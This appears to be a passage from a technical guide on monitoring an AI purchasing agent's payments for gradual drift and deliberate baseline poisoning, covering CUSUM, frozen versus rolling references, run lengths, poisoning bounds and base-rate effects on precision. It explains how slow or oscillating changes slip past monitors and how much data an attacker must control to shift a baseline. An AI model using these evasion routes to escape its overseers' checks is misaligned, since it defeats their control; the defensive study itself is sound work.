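Suppose the agent spends $1,130, $960 and $1,210 on three consecutive days. The first day is $130 above the mean, and subtracting the allowance leaves a sum of $80. The second day would take the sum to $80 − $40 − $50 = −$10, so the monitor sets it to zero. After the third day, the sum is $160.

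*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), explains both adjustments. The allowance makes the sum tend to fall unless average spending has risen by more than $50. Without it, the sum would wander further and further from zero even if the average never changed. The reset at zero prevents a run of days of low spending from cancelling out the excess that follows.

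On the noiseless path, where spending rises by exactly $5 a day, the sum stays at zero for ten days because the daily excess is no larger than the allowance.

| Day | Spending | Excess after the $50 allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,050 | $0 | $0 |
| 11 | $1,055 | $5 | $5 |
| 15 | $1,075 | $25 | $75 |
| 20 | $1,100 | $50 | $275 |
| 23 | $1,115 | $65 | $455 |
| 24 | $1,120 | $70 | $525 |

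The test's detection delay, the time from the start of a change to the first flag, is 24 working days, or 960 payments. By then the agent has spent $1,500 more than it would have at the old rate. With normally distributed scatter, the test has a better than even chance of firing by day 24, while the daily check against the same frozen mean takes 31 days to reach an even chance.

When CUSUM fires, the operator will want to know when the change began. Bourazas gives the usual estimate, which is the first day after the sum was last at zero. This works well for a sudden jump, but here it gives day 11, although the drift started on day 1. A reviewer investigating a gradual change should therefore look at payments from before the estimated date.

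CUSUM has to measure deviations from a frozen mean. If the monitor used the rolling reference with λ = 0.1 instead, the daily gap would approach $50 without exceeding it. The allowance would cancel the whole gap each day, so the sum would stay at zero on the noiseless path.

The usual rule sets the allowance at half of the change that the operator wants to detect, so $50 suits a lasting rise of $100. Bourazas reproduces a table of limits that give the same rate of false alarms for different allowances. Applying the limits for one false alarm every 500 days to the $5 drift gives these results:

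| Allowance | Limit | Fires on day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,189 | 24 |
| $25 | $727 | 22 |
| $50 | $439 | 23 |
| $100 | $232 | 30 |
| $150 | $147 | 38 |

The choice of allowance makes little difference between $10 and $50. Larger allowances delay the flag because the sum starts growing only when the daily excess exceeds the allowance.

This version of the test detects only increases in spending. A second sum, which adds up shortfalls in the same way, detects falls. A fall may also need attention, for example if the agent has stopped renewing software that the firm still uses.

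### Average run length

The operator has to weigh quick detection against false alarms. The standard measure for both is the average run length, which *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) defines as the average number of points until the test gives a signal. When each point is one working day's total, the average run length is measured in working days. It should be long while the agent's behaviour is unchanged and short after the behaviour changes.

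If the totals are normally distributed, a daily check at three standard deviations on either side of the mean gives a false alarm about once in 370 days, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)* by SigmaXL, a statistical software vendor. SigmaXL also publishes average run lengths for a CUSUM with the purchasing agent's settings, an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same average run length when there is no change.

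| | Daily check, three standard deviations | CUSUM, allowance $50, limit $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending has not changed | 370 days | 465 days |
| Spending has risen by $100 and stays there | 44 days | 10 days |

Both columns cover rises and falls. The 44 days come from the normal distribution, because after a $100 rise about 2.3% of totals, or one in 44, exceed $1,300. CUSUM detects the rise about four times as quickly, with fewer false alarms.

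The CUSUM's advantage depends on the change lasting. If the agent spends $1,400 on a single day and then returns to normal, the daily check flags that day, while the CUSUM rises to $350 and falls back. Bourazas notes that operators often run both kinds of test together for this reason.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) tests an adaptive CUSUM on real escalator maintenance records. The CUSUM fired by the 16th observation, even with a limit set for one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A check of individual observations detected nothing, even with a limit loose enough for one false alarm in 50. The CUSUM was the paper's own proposal, but the result is what theory predicts for records with small, persistent changes and no extreme values.

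The daily check averages 370 days between false alarms, but if the totals are independent, it still has about a 49% chance of at least one in its first year of 250 working days. An operator with 100 such agents would see a false alarm roughly every four days, or every five days with CUSUM.

The operator can also shorten the detection delay after an event that makes a change more likely, such as a new model. Giving the CUSUM a head start of $250, half its limit, reduces the average delay for a $100 rise from 10.4 days to 6.4, according to SigmaXL. The average time to a false alarm falls from 465 days to 430. The 6.4-day average applies only if spending has already changed when the sum starts. If it changes months later, the head start will usually have disappeared.

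Most published run lengths are for a sudden jump to a new level. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, pointed out that a genuine signal may come from a gradual change, and calculated run lengths for that case. Knoth's *Package 'spc'* (2024) includes the calculation for a drifting mean. An operator worried about slow drift should use run lengths for gradual change, because the ten-day delay in the table applies only if the whole $100 rise happens at once.

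### Independence and stability

The published run lengths assume that each day's total is independent of the others, which may not be true of an agent's totals. If the firm refits an office over two weeks, one expensive day will tend to follow another, which statisticians call positive autocorrelation. If the agent stocks up on Mondays and buys less on Tuesdays, its totals have negative autocorrelation.

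Bourazas shows how correlation between consecutive daily totals affects a CUSUM that should have a false alarm every 200 days on average. When each total carries over half of the previous day's distance from the mean, false alarms occur every 38 days on average. When it carries over half with the opposite sign, they occur every 743 days on average, and the test becomes slow to detect real changes.

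The standard remedy is to predict each total from the preceding days and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, or residuals. For the purchasing agent, an expensive Tuesday after an expensive Monday would count for less. But the method also hides part of a lasting change. If the prediction carries over half of yesterday's distance from the mean, a permanent $100 rise produces an error of $100 on the first day but only $50 on each later day, because the prediction has risen by $50.

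CUSUM also assumes a stable and correctly measured baseline. Suppose the agent's true average is $1,025, but the firm freezes the baseline at $1,000. An error of this size would be ordinary with 16 days of history. In Bourazas's example, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation reduces the average run length from 200 days to about 56. The test would keep detecting the baseline error even though the agent had not changed. With 64 days of history, the typical error is about $12.50, which is one reason to wait before freezing the mean.

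Wider scatter alone can also trigger the test. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, the same run length falls from 200 days to about 15. An agent that starts combining small orders into a few large ones might cause this without spending more in total. To find out whether a CUSUM flag reflects higher average spending or only wider scatter, a reviewer can compare the average and standard deviation before and after the suspected date.

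### Comparing an early period with a recent one

A monitor can also compare two averages instead of judging single days, such as the mean of the last ten working days and the mean of the last 64, which includes those ten. When spending has risen by $5 a day for at least 64 days, the ten-day mean is $135 higher. If daily totals scatter independently with a standard deviation of $100, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of only about $29, so the drift produces a difference of more than four and a half standard deviations. Both means move with the agent, but the check still works because averaging removes most of the scatter that hides the drift from a daily check. However, the difference stops growing at $135, and a drift of $1 a day would produce a difference of only $27, which is too small to distinguish reliably from the scatter.

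*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool's behaviour across periods to protect agents from malicious tools. The agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. After a set number of uses has established a baseline, the system periodically compares it with a recent window. A language model then judges whether the tool's behaviour has drifted and gives its reasons. Earlier checks test the tool with invented requests before the agent uses it and confine its effects while it runs.

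Zhou and colleagues tested six models on several kinds of attack. The most relevant is the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until the agent trusts it and then turns malicious. Without protection, the models stopped none of these attacks. With all the checks in place, they stopped 79% to 98% on average. The comparison of periods contributed 1 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the earlier checks caught the rest. In the other five groups of attacks, the comparison caught nothing that the earlier checks had missed.

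The complete system also wrongly flagged between 2% and 29% of harmless servers on average, again depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of these errors came from comparing periods. Rug pulls are abrupt once they begin, so the results provide little evidence about changes made in steps as small as $5 a day.

### Fernandez's comparison of rolling and frozen references

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, compared the two kinds of reference using a simulated agent that chooses among six tools. The simulation ran for 300 steps, the first 50 of which were for learning. At first, 75% of the agent's choices were safe tools, such as one that reads data, 20% were moderately risky and 5% were risky. After step 50, these shares moved gradually towards 15%, 75% and 10%. None of the choices was forbidden, so a program that checked each action against fixed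 rules flagged nothing.

Fernandez proves that a program that only checks whether an agent's actions obey rules cannot determine whether the agent still behaves as it did when it was approved. An agent can change its mix of tools without breaking any rule, and the program's output is then the same as if the mix had not changed. The proof assumes that rules judge each action on its own, which Fernandez says is true of every practical enforcement system he knows of. Spending limits are an exception because whether a payment fits a monthly budget depends on earlier payments.

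The rolling monitor compared the agent's recent mix of tools with the agent's own history using Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its score peaked at 0.388 on step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end. Fernandez attributes the fall to the reference absorbing the drifted behaviour, and expects the score to approach zero in long operation. The frozen monitor used a snapshot from the learning steps and never updated it.

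These results do not show that the frozen monitor detected the drift better. Its final score was 0.217, lower than the rolling score even after the rolling score had fallen. The two scores are also on different scales, because the rolling score contains only the divergence, while the frozen score is a weighted sum of divergence (40%), the average risk of the chosen tools (35%) and the depth of delegation, or how far the agent has passed tasks on to other agents (25%). The frozen score was already 0.154 before the drift, so the drift raised it by only 0.063. Its divergence component alone was 0.243 over the last 50 steps, also below the rolling score.

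A fair comparison would set each monitor's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on runs without drift, then count the steps until each one fires. Fernandez reports no common false-alarm rate. The frozen score first reached his threshold of 0.20 at step 256, more than 200 steps after the drift began, but he gives no equivalent delay for the rolling monitor.

The explanation for the falling score is also uncertain. According to the lag calculation, the gap should settle under steady drift and shrink only after the drift stops, but Fernandez's description implies that the mix of tools kept changing until the last step. Chance could explain part of the fall, because it occurred within 38 steps of the score's peak in a single random run, and the monitor's window was 30 steps long. The 1,000-step runs could have tested the prediction that the rolling score approaches zero, but Fernandez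 reports only the frozen score for them.

In another scenario, the agent delegated tasks more and more deeply while its choice of tools stayed much the same. The frozen monitor's score ended at 0.389 and the rolling monitor's at 0.201. The frozen monitor had an advantage because only it measured delegation depth. A rolling monitor with the same feature might have done as well.

Fernandez also ran a small agent built with the LangGraph framework, using a program that chose tools at random in place of a language model. In six runs, the frozen score crossed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began. The score therefore responds to drift in more than one random run, but Fernandez again had no rolling monitor for comparison. The lag calculation better supports using a frozen reference, because it shows how the agent's spending can double while the gap stays at $50.

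### Gradual corruption in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied gradual change in four simulated robots that had learned to move by trial and error. For each robot, a neural network predicted the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action, and Hong's monitors tracked the prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong corrupted the velocity readings for up to 700 more steps, adding an error that either grew steadily or oscillated around zero.

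The monitors almost never detected the steadily growing error below a certain growth rate, but almost always detected it at slightly higher rates. This threshold depended on the robot and the monitor's settings. For one robot, the error had to grow about 13 times as fast to be detected under the strictest settings as under the most sensitive ones. Some of the apparent sensitivity came from false alarms. For the robot Walker2d, monitors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift.

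None of the monitors detected the oscillating error at any strength. Hong explains that the positive and negative errors cancel over each cycle, so they leave no lasting trace in the prediction error. At one setting, steady drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to about 202 times its normal level, while oscillation left it at 0.8 times. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the pattern, because the steady error grows at every step and ends up 700 times as large as the oscillation's peak. However, the strongest oscillations were larger than some steady errors that the monitors did detect, so size alone does not explain why the monitors missed them.

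Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any monitor fired. At one intermediate drift strength, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the monitor needed about 50 steps of data. Even with almost no drift, Hopper fell in about half of the runs.

Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. CUSUM assumes a stable signal, and Hong concludes that it is unsuited to this one because the prediction error is unstable even under normal conditions. He does not give the allowance or limit, so it is unclear how much a different setting would have helped.

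Hong's numbers do not carry over to payments. The thresholds apply to errors in a robot's velocity readings and cannot be converted into dollars a day. The 95% figure depends on a neural network's errors during movement, whereas an agent's daily totals may be stable or unstable for different reasons. An operator can check how stable they are by replaying accepted payments through CUSUM, as with velocity counts.

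Oscillation could also escape a payment monitor, for a reason that is easier to check. If the agent alternates between $1,080 and $920 a day, no daily total is far from the $1,000 mean, and the CUSUM alternates between $30 and zero. The firm spends no more than before on average, but some of the money on the higher-spending days could be going to the wrong payee. A monitor that also records payees and items might detect this, whereas Hong's monitors had only the prediction error.

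Drift in payments can also cause losses before it is detected. If the firm could tolerate at most $1,000 of unexplained spending in total, the $5 drift would exceed that amount on day 20, four days before CUSUM flagged it on the noiseless path. Lowering the CUSUM limit from $500 to $250 would move the flag to day 20, but it would also cut the average time between false alarms for rises in spending from about 930 days to fewer than 70.

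## Deliberate poisoning of a baseline

Baseline poisoning means deliberately shaping the data that a baseline learns from, so that later harmful behaviour looks normal. Suppose the purchasing agent's paper supplier raises the price of a $25 carton by 1% a week. No single increase exceeds 42 cents, but after a year the carton costs about $42. A monitor that compares each price with the supplier's recent charges would probably have flagged a jump to $42 in the first week, but it flags none of these small increases.

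Srivastava and Paul list deliberate poisoning of the baseline as one of the disadvantages of using history. A check that evaluates each request on its own stores no baseline that a seller could gradually shift.

### Drift, forgery and misuse within the baseline

Three other problems resemble poisoning but need different remedies.

| Case | Are the records true? | Does anyone intend harm? | Does the harm depend on a shifted baseline? |
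|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent drift: paper prices rise for every customer | Yes | No | No |
| Poisoning: one supplier raises its price in small steps until a large overcharge looks normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forgery: an intruder adds invented payments to the history | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse within an honest baseline: the supplier charges $32.50 once for a $25 carton | Yes | Yes | No |

Innocent drift and poisoning can produce identical payments, so an operator needs outside evidence, such as the prices other customers pay, to tell them apart.

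To detect forgery, Sharif's draft requires every logged event to carry a signature, a sequence number and a hash of the previous event (a short code computed from its contents). An invented, altered or missing event then breaks the chain. These checks don't flag the $42 carton, because the agent really did pay $42 for it.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed an early classification of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* It sorts attacks by whether they influence what a system learns or target a system that has already learned, and by whether they cause misses or false alarms. Poisoning influences learning in order to cause misses. The single $32.50 charge is also meant to go undetected, but it exploits the tolerance that an unpoisoned baseline already has.

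### Who can shape the history

A seller controls its own prices and charges, but not what other suppliers charge. The paper supplier receives 200 of the agent's 800 monthly payments, so it supplies a quarter of the data.

An intruder who has taken over the agent can influence every payment. But shifting the baseline slowly is risky, because the firm may discover the break-in by other means before the baseline has moved far.

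When a payment company or another outside party runs the monitor, the agent's operator is also a suspect. A dishonest operator could let an agent build up a harmless record before using the agent for fraud. Srivastava and Paul list this "warm-up fraud" among the established tricks in card payments, but their benchmark has no attack class for a dishonest operator.

### The argument in four steps

The case against a baseline that learns continually runs as follows:

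1. The monitor learns from the payments it accepts.
2. It accepts payments that depart slightly from the reference.
3. Accepted departures in the same direction add up.
4. Someone who keeps supplying such departures can therefore move the reference as far as they like.

A defender can dispute any of the three premises, or accept the conclusion and limit the harm that a shifted baseline allows. The third premise is the most open to dispute, because how far the baseline moves depends on how long past payments influence it and on how many honest payments the monitor also receives.

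### Controlling what the monitor learns

The first premise fails if the reference is frozen, because accepted payments cannot move it. The reference still has to be built from a clean history and updated after approved growth.

As a compromise, the monitor can propose a new baseline, perhaps every 20 working days, for a person to approve or reject. By then the purchasing agent has made 800 payments totalling $20,000. Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, so checking every payment would cost $800, or 4% of the spending. In their production traffic, one review costs 143 times as much as the median payment. An operator whose agents make payments that small can afford to review only a summary and a small sample.

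The reviewer also has to compare each proposed baseline with both the previous one and the original, because small increases compound. If twelve monthly reviews each approve a 3% increase over the previous month, the daily mean rises from $1,000 to $1,426, although no single review approves an increase of more than $42.

A program can do part of the work of screening training data. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) on the spam filter SpamBayes. RONI trains the filter with and without a candidate message and compares how well the two versions classify messages whose correct labels are already known. If adding the message makes the filter noticeably worse, RONI keeps it out of the training data.

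RONI rejected every message in one group of attacks, which packed emails with ordinary words so that the filter would learn to treat legitimate mail as spam. It did much worse against attacks designed to block one particular future email. It removed 7% of those attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. According to Nelson, this is because a narrow attack hardly affects the messages used for the test.

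Even without an attack, RONI rejected about 3% of harmless training messages. With RONI, the filter classified 95% of legitimate mail correctly, down from 98%, but caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. RONI requires a lot of computing, and Nelson warns that it may slow learning by rejecting examples of a new kind of spam.

A payment monitor could run a similar test before adopting a new baseline, checking whether it would still flag a fixed set of bad payments, including the $300 toner and a $42 carton. The set has to include the kind of harm the operator fears, since Nelson's results suggest that a general test will overlook a narrow change.

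### Accepting smaller departures

An operator cannot deny the second premise entirely. A monitor that accepted no departures would flag almost every day, because the agent's spending varies.

A tighter limit helps only a little. Suppose the monitor flags totals more than $300 above an exponentially weighted mean with λ = 0.1, so that one accepted total can raise the mean by at most $30. Lowering the limit to $150 reduces that maximum to $15, but if totals are normally distributed, false alarms for high spending rise from one day in 741 to one in 15. An attacker then needs twice as long to move the mean, while the operator gets 50 times as many false alarms.

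CUSUM limits small departures better because it adds them up, provided that it measures them from a frozen mean.

### How memory limits movement

The third premise depends on how much weight each new observation gets. Let r be the largest distance from the mean that the monitor accepts, which is $300 for the agent's daily totals. An exponentially weighted mean moves by λ times the distance, so *i* accepted totals can move it by at most

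movement ≤ i × λ × r

This has no ceiling, because the hundredth total counts as much on arrival as the first.

A mean over the whole history gives every new total less weight than the one before. If the monitor starts with *n* clean totals, the first new one moves the mean by at most r/(n + 1), the second by at most r/(n + 2), and so on. The sum of these steps grows only logarithmically:

movement ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n)

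Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph established a bound of this kind in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave another proof in the form above and extended the analysis to monitors that discard past points. Their monitor flags any point further than r from the mean of past points. With a memory fixed at *n* points, the mean can move by up to r × i/n, the same as for an exponentially weighted mean with λ = 1/n.

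The table applies these bounds to the purchasing agent, with r at $300 and 64 clean days at the start.

| Accepted daily totals | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1/64 | Mean of the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1,800 | $281 | $198 |
| 250 | $7,500 | $1,172 | $477 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $4,688 | $843 |

These bounds are worst cases. They assume the attacker knows the monitor's exact state, controls every new total and always supplies the most extreme one the monitor will accept. Kloft and Laskov defend the first assumption on the principle that security should not depend on keeping a method secret. The bounds also assume a clean start and a fixed r.

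Kloft and Laskov consider several rules for choosing which old point to drop, and none stops the mean from moving steadily. When the rule dropped the stored point most similar to the new one, the mean in simulations still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster when the data had more features, even though this rule might be expected to preserve older, more varied behaviour. Dropping the oldest point, as a 64-day sliding window does, lets a steady rise eventually reach about $9 a day without exceeding the $300 limit. This is roughly twice the rate for λ = 1/64, because each new total replaces a much lower one.

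Retraining less often also limits how far an attacker can move the mean. Nelson's account of the 2006 work includes a bound on this movement for a monitor that keeps all its data but retrains only a set number of times. If the monitor starts with 64 clean totals and retrains after each new one, an attacker needs at least 110 accepted totals to move the mean by $300. If it retrains only twice, the attacker needs at least 192, and if it retrains only once, the mean cannot move that far.

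Long memory also makes the baseline slow to follow legitimate changes. Suppose that after the agent has worked for 1,000 days, the firm approves a permanent increase from $1,000 to $1,200 a day. After another 250 days, the mean of the whole history has risen by only $40. Kloft and Laskov consider this a serious drawback, as does Nelson, since the usual reason for updating a baseline is to keep up with change.

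### Honest payments pull the mean back

The bounds are much lower when an attacker supplies only part of the data. Suppose the monitor keeps an exponentially weighted mean of payment amounts, starting at $25, and accepts payments up to $47 above it. The paper supplier makes a quarter of the charges and inflates each one as much as the monitor allows. Each inflated charge moves the mean up by λ × $47. The other three quarters of the payments still average $25, so each pulls the mean back by λ times the distance it has moved. The two effects balance when

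0.25 × $47 = 0.75 × distance moved

The mean therefore settles about $16 above its starting point, however long the supplier continues. In general, if the attacker supplies a share ν (nu) of the data, the expected movement is at most

r × ν / (1 − ν)

The length of the memory determines how quickly the mean approaches this ceiling, but does not change the ceiling itself.

Kloft and Laskov tested the bound on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at the research institute Fraunhofer FIRST and on 69 attacks of 20 kinds. They calculated that an attacker would have to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack, for the monitor to accept the attack. The formula's prediction of 15.2% for one attack was quite accurate, since in a simulation that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

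All these attacks lay less than a fifth of r outside the accepted range. Payments only slightly above the limit are likewise easier to get accepted than much larger ones. If the monitor initially accepts payments up to $72, an attacker would need to supply 16% of the agent's payments to get an $81 payment accepted, but 83% for a $300 payment.

How an operator divides the history can remove this protection. If the monitor keeps a separate price baseline for the paper supplier, all the data comes from that supplier and no honest payments pull the mean back. A baseline of daily totals has a similar weakness, because the supplier's charges affect the total on every day it makes a sale. Separate baselines make a sudden overcharge easier to notice but give each seller more control over its own baseline. An operator can freeze each supplier's separate baseline, or compare the supplier with other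 sellers of the same goods.

The bound also assumes that the monitor keeps accepting the honest payments. As the mean moves, some may fall outside the accepted range, and the monitor then stops learning from them. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the monitor restore a safe baseline and stop updating if the false-alarm rate rises above a chosen level. With that level at 0.5%, the bound for an attacker who supplies a quarter of the data rises only from 0.333r to 0.340r.

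Kloft and Laskov suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-alarm rate before learning from the data. This suits a busy website better than the purchasing agent, which makes only 40 payments a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the agent would trigger about one false alarm every five days, so the operator would need weeks of payments to notice an increase. Somebody would also have to check which flags were false, and a legitimate January peak could stop the updates while the firm's needs were changing.

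### Robust estimators and ANTIDOTE

A robust estimator, such as the median, limits the influence of extreme values. If someone inflates a fifth of the agent's daily totals and the rest remain normally distributed, the median rises by about $32, however large the inflated totals are. If they inflate two fifths, it rises by about $97. The median does not help when the daily totals rise steadily by a few dollars a day, because the median of a steadily rising series equals its mean.

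Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied poisoning in a computer network detector that used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic. The detector flagged traffic that those patterns did not explain. An attacker could add extra traffic, called chaff, during training so that the detector learned a pattern resembling a later attack. They developed a more robust detector called ANTIDOTE.

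Nelson's dissertation reports the tests, which used traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes in the United States. The original detector and ANTIDOTE performed similarly on clean data. With 10% chaff, the original detector's trade-off between detections and false alarms became significantly worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. Nelson also tested poisoning that increased each week, which raised the original detector's miss rate within a few weeks when the increases were large and over many weeks when they were small.

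The designers also gave the robust method a new threshold formula, because the one that worked for the original detector would have flagged too much normal traffic. An operator who replaces a mean and standard deviation with robust estimates should likewise recalculate the false-alarm rate on accepted payments.

Neither set of experiments involved payments. Web requests and network traffic arrive in far greater numbers than an office's purchases, and their legitimate variation may be quite different. Srivastava and Paul did test payment detectors, but against attacks they fixed in advance, and they leave adversaries that adapt to the monitor for future work.

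### When the accepted range grows too

All the bounds above assume a fixed r. In the journal version of their paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) warn that if a monitor learned r from the data, an attacker could poison r as well. A monitor that regularly updates its standard deviation has this weakness, because a steady rise in spending also makes spending look more variable.

Sharif's draft relies on a 90-day baseline to reveal poisoning of the 24-hour one, so it matters whether the 90-day window moves forward with time. The draft does not specify this.

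Suppose daily spending rises by $5, as in the earlier drift example, and the monitor scores each day's total against the long-term baseline. The table shows the average score after the rise has lasted the whole window. The frozen reference keeps its original mean of $1,000 and standard deviation of $100.

| Long-term reference | Gap | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, after 90 working days of drift | $450 | $100 | 4.5 |
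| Rolling, 90 working days | $228 | $164 | 1.4 |
| Rolling, 90 calendar days (64 working days) | $163 | $136 | 1.2 |

The standard deviation of the rolling window combines the original scatter of $100 with the spread of the rising line. For 90 daily steps of $5, it is

√(100² + 5² × (90² − 1) / 12) = $164

Once a rise fills the window, the gap and the spread both grow in proportion to the daily step, so the average score cannot exceed about 1.75, however fast the rise. A fast rise would still trigger a flag in its first days, when the window contains mostly old totals, but a slow one stays well below a threshold of three except on an occasional unusually expensive day.

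Comparing the two baselines with each other works better if the short one is long enough. The 24 hours Sharif recommends contain only one daily total, so its scatter isn't averaged out. The earlier comparison of a ten-day mean with a 64-day mean still works against the $5 drift, because the difference between the two means scores 3.4 even with the inflated standard deviation of $136.

It is therefore safer to read the draft as saying that the long-term baseline should stay fixed until someone approves a new one. Sharif also requires operators to preserve this baseline when they replace an agent's signing key or hand the agent over to another party. Otherwise, an attacker could use a new key to start again with an empty history.

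### Checks outside the agent's history

Even if someone succeeds in moving the reference, other checks can limit the damage.

A peer group provides a reference that one agent's payments hardly affect. The comparison fails if the paper supplier raises its price for every office in the group. An attacker might also create new agents to make a false peer group look normal, which is another reason for the signed membership lists in Sharif's draft. The operator has to find agents that do comparable work and will get false alarms when one office grows faster than the others.

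Signed change records help an investigator rule out innocent explanations. If spending has risen by 30% but the records show no change in the agent's model, instructions or suppliers, the operator has reason to check prices and quantities. However, the records detect abrupt changes better than gradual poisoning. The firm also has to protect the signing keys and log every change, including routine ones.

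A limit that a person sets independently of history limits the loss. If the firm caps daily spending at $1,300, the $5-a-day drift reaches the cap on day 60 and stops there, however far the baseline has shifted. An agent that then keeps spending at the cap spends $300 a day above the old average, or $75,000 over a working year of 250 days. A lower cap would reduce that loss but would also block more legitimate purchases.

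Comparing charges with the supplier's published prices is more precise than a spending cap. It reveals even the first 25-cent increase, and a monitor that keeps a running total of the excess can count trivial differences without raising an alarm over each one. Somebody has to keep the list prices current and match them to the right goods. The comparison does not detect an intruder who buys goods the firm doesn't need at their normal price, so the operator would also have to check purchases against approved requests.

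A payment company that distrusts an agent's operator has fewer options, because the operator controls the agent from its first payment, can sign false change records and can approve its own unnecessary purchases. The company can still compare the agent with similar agents run by independent operators and impose its own spending limits. It can also keep those limits low for new agents and require evidence from outside the payment record before raising them, though this also restricts honest newcomers.

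## Measuring false alarms and missed anomalies

An operator choosing between baselines, limits and outside checks needs to know how often each one is wrong. The answer depends on what the operator counts as one case, how rare bad payments are, and how it learns which payments were bad.

### Four outcomes of a decision

Here, a payment is bad if it is harmful or unauthorised, and acceptable otherwise. The monitor either flags each payment or lets it pass.

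| | Bad payment | Acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | True flag | False alarm |
| Monitor lets it pass | Miss | Correct pass |

Three ratios summarise a large number of such decisions:

recall = true flags / (true flags + misses)

false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)

precision = true flags / (true flags + false alarms)

Recall is the share of bad payments the monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable payments it flags, and an operator caps this share by setting a review budget. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are bad. No single ratio is enough. For example, a monitor that flags every payment has a recall of 100%.

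### Rare harm and the base rate

Suppose a payment company handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the bad payments, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable ones, or 9,999. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

A reviewer would have to open about 112 flags to find one bad payment.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, hides this problem. The monitor is right 99.0% of the time, but a monitor that never flags anything, and so misses every anomaly, is right 99.99% of the time.

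*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the base-rate fallacy to detecting attacks on computers. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, and the fallacy is to judge an alarm without taking it into account. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten entries. If the detector flags all 20 of those entries and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% are right.

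Recall affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. At the lower false-positive rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. If the payment company caught all 100 bad payments, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.3%.

Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms long before precision fell to 2%. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false.

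Tests can conceal the base-rate problem because they usually contain far more fraud than real traffic does. Fawcett and Provost tested their telephone-fraud detector on sets in which 20% of the cases were fraudulent. In a test with that mix, the payment company's monitor would have a precision of 96%. An operator can correct for the difference by recalculating precision with the expected share of bad payments, *b*:

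precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

Acting on every flag wastes effort when bad cases are rare, but ignoring flags makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" to avoid both extremes. A payment monitor could also wait for more evidence before acting. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is compromised, and a daily check flags 90% of compromised agents and 1% of honest ones. After one flag, the probability that the agent is compromised is 0.9%. After flags on two consecutive days it is 45%, and after three it is 99%. These figures assume that an honest agent's false alarms are independent from one day to the next, which is often wrong. An honest agent that has switched to a more expensive supplier may trigger the same false alarm every day.

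### Two curves for comparing monitors

Changing a monitor's threshold changes both its recall and its false-positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold. Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that every such curve includes a monitor that flags nothing, where both rates are zero, and one that flags everything, where both are 100%. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen bad payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random scores give an area of about 0.5, and perfect scores give 1.

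A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. With random scores, precision is about equal to the base rate at every threshold, so the area under the curve is too. For the payment company, that would be 0.0001.

The curves can give quite different impressions of the same monitors. Suppose the company has a choice between two.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 80% |
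| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Flags to review | 10,089 | 1,080 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |

On an ROC curve, both points lie close to the left edge, and A looks better because it is higher. A precision-recall curve shows that B's flags are about eight times as likely to be right as A's.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reports results for six real detectors on 250 data series in which typically 0.34% of the points were anomalous. The best median area under the ROC curve was 0.99, which looks almost perfect, but the best median area under the precision-recall curve was 0.51.

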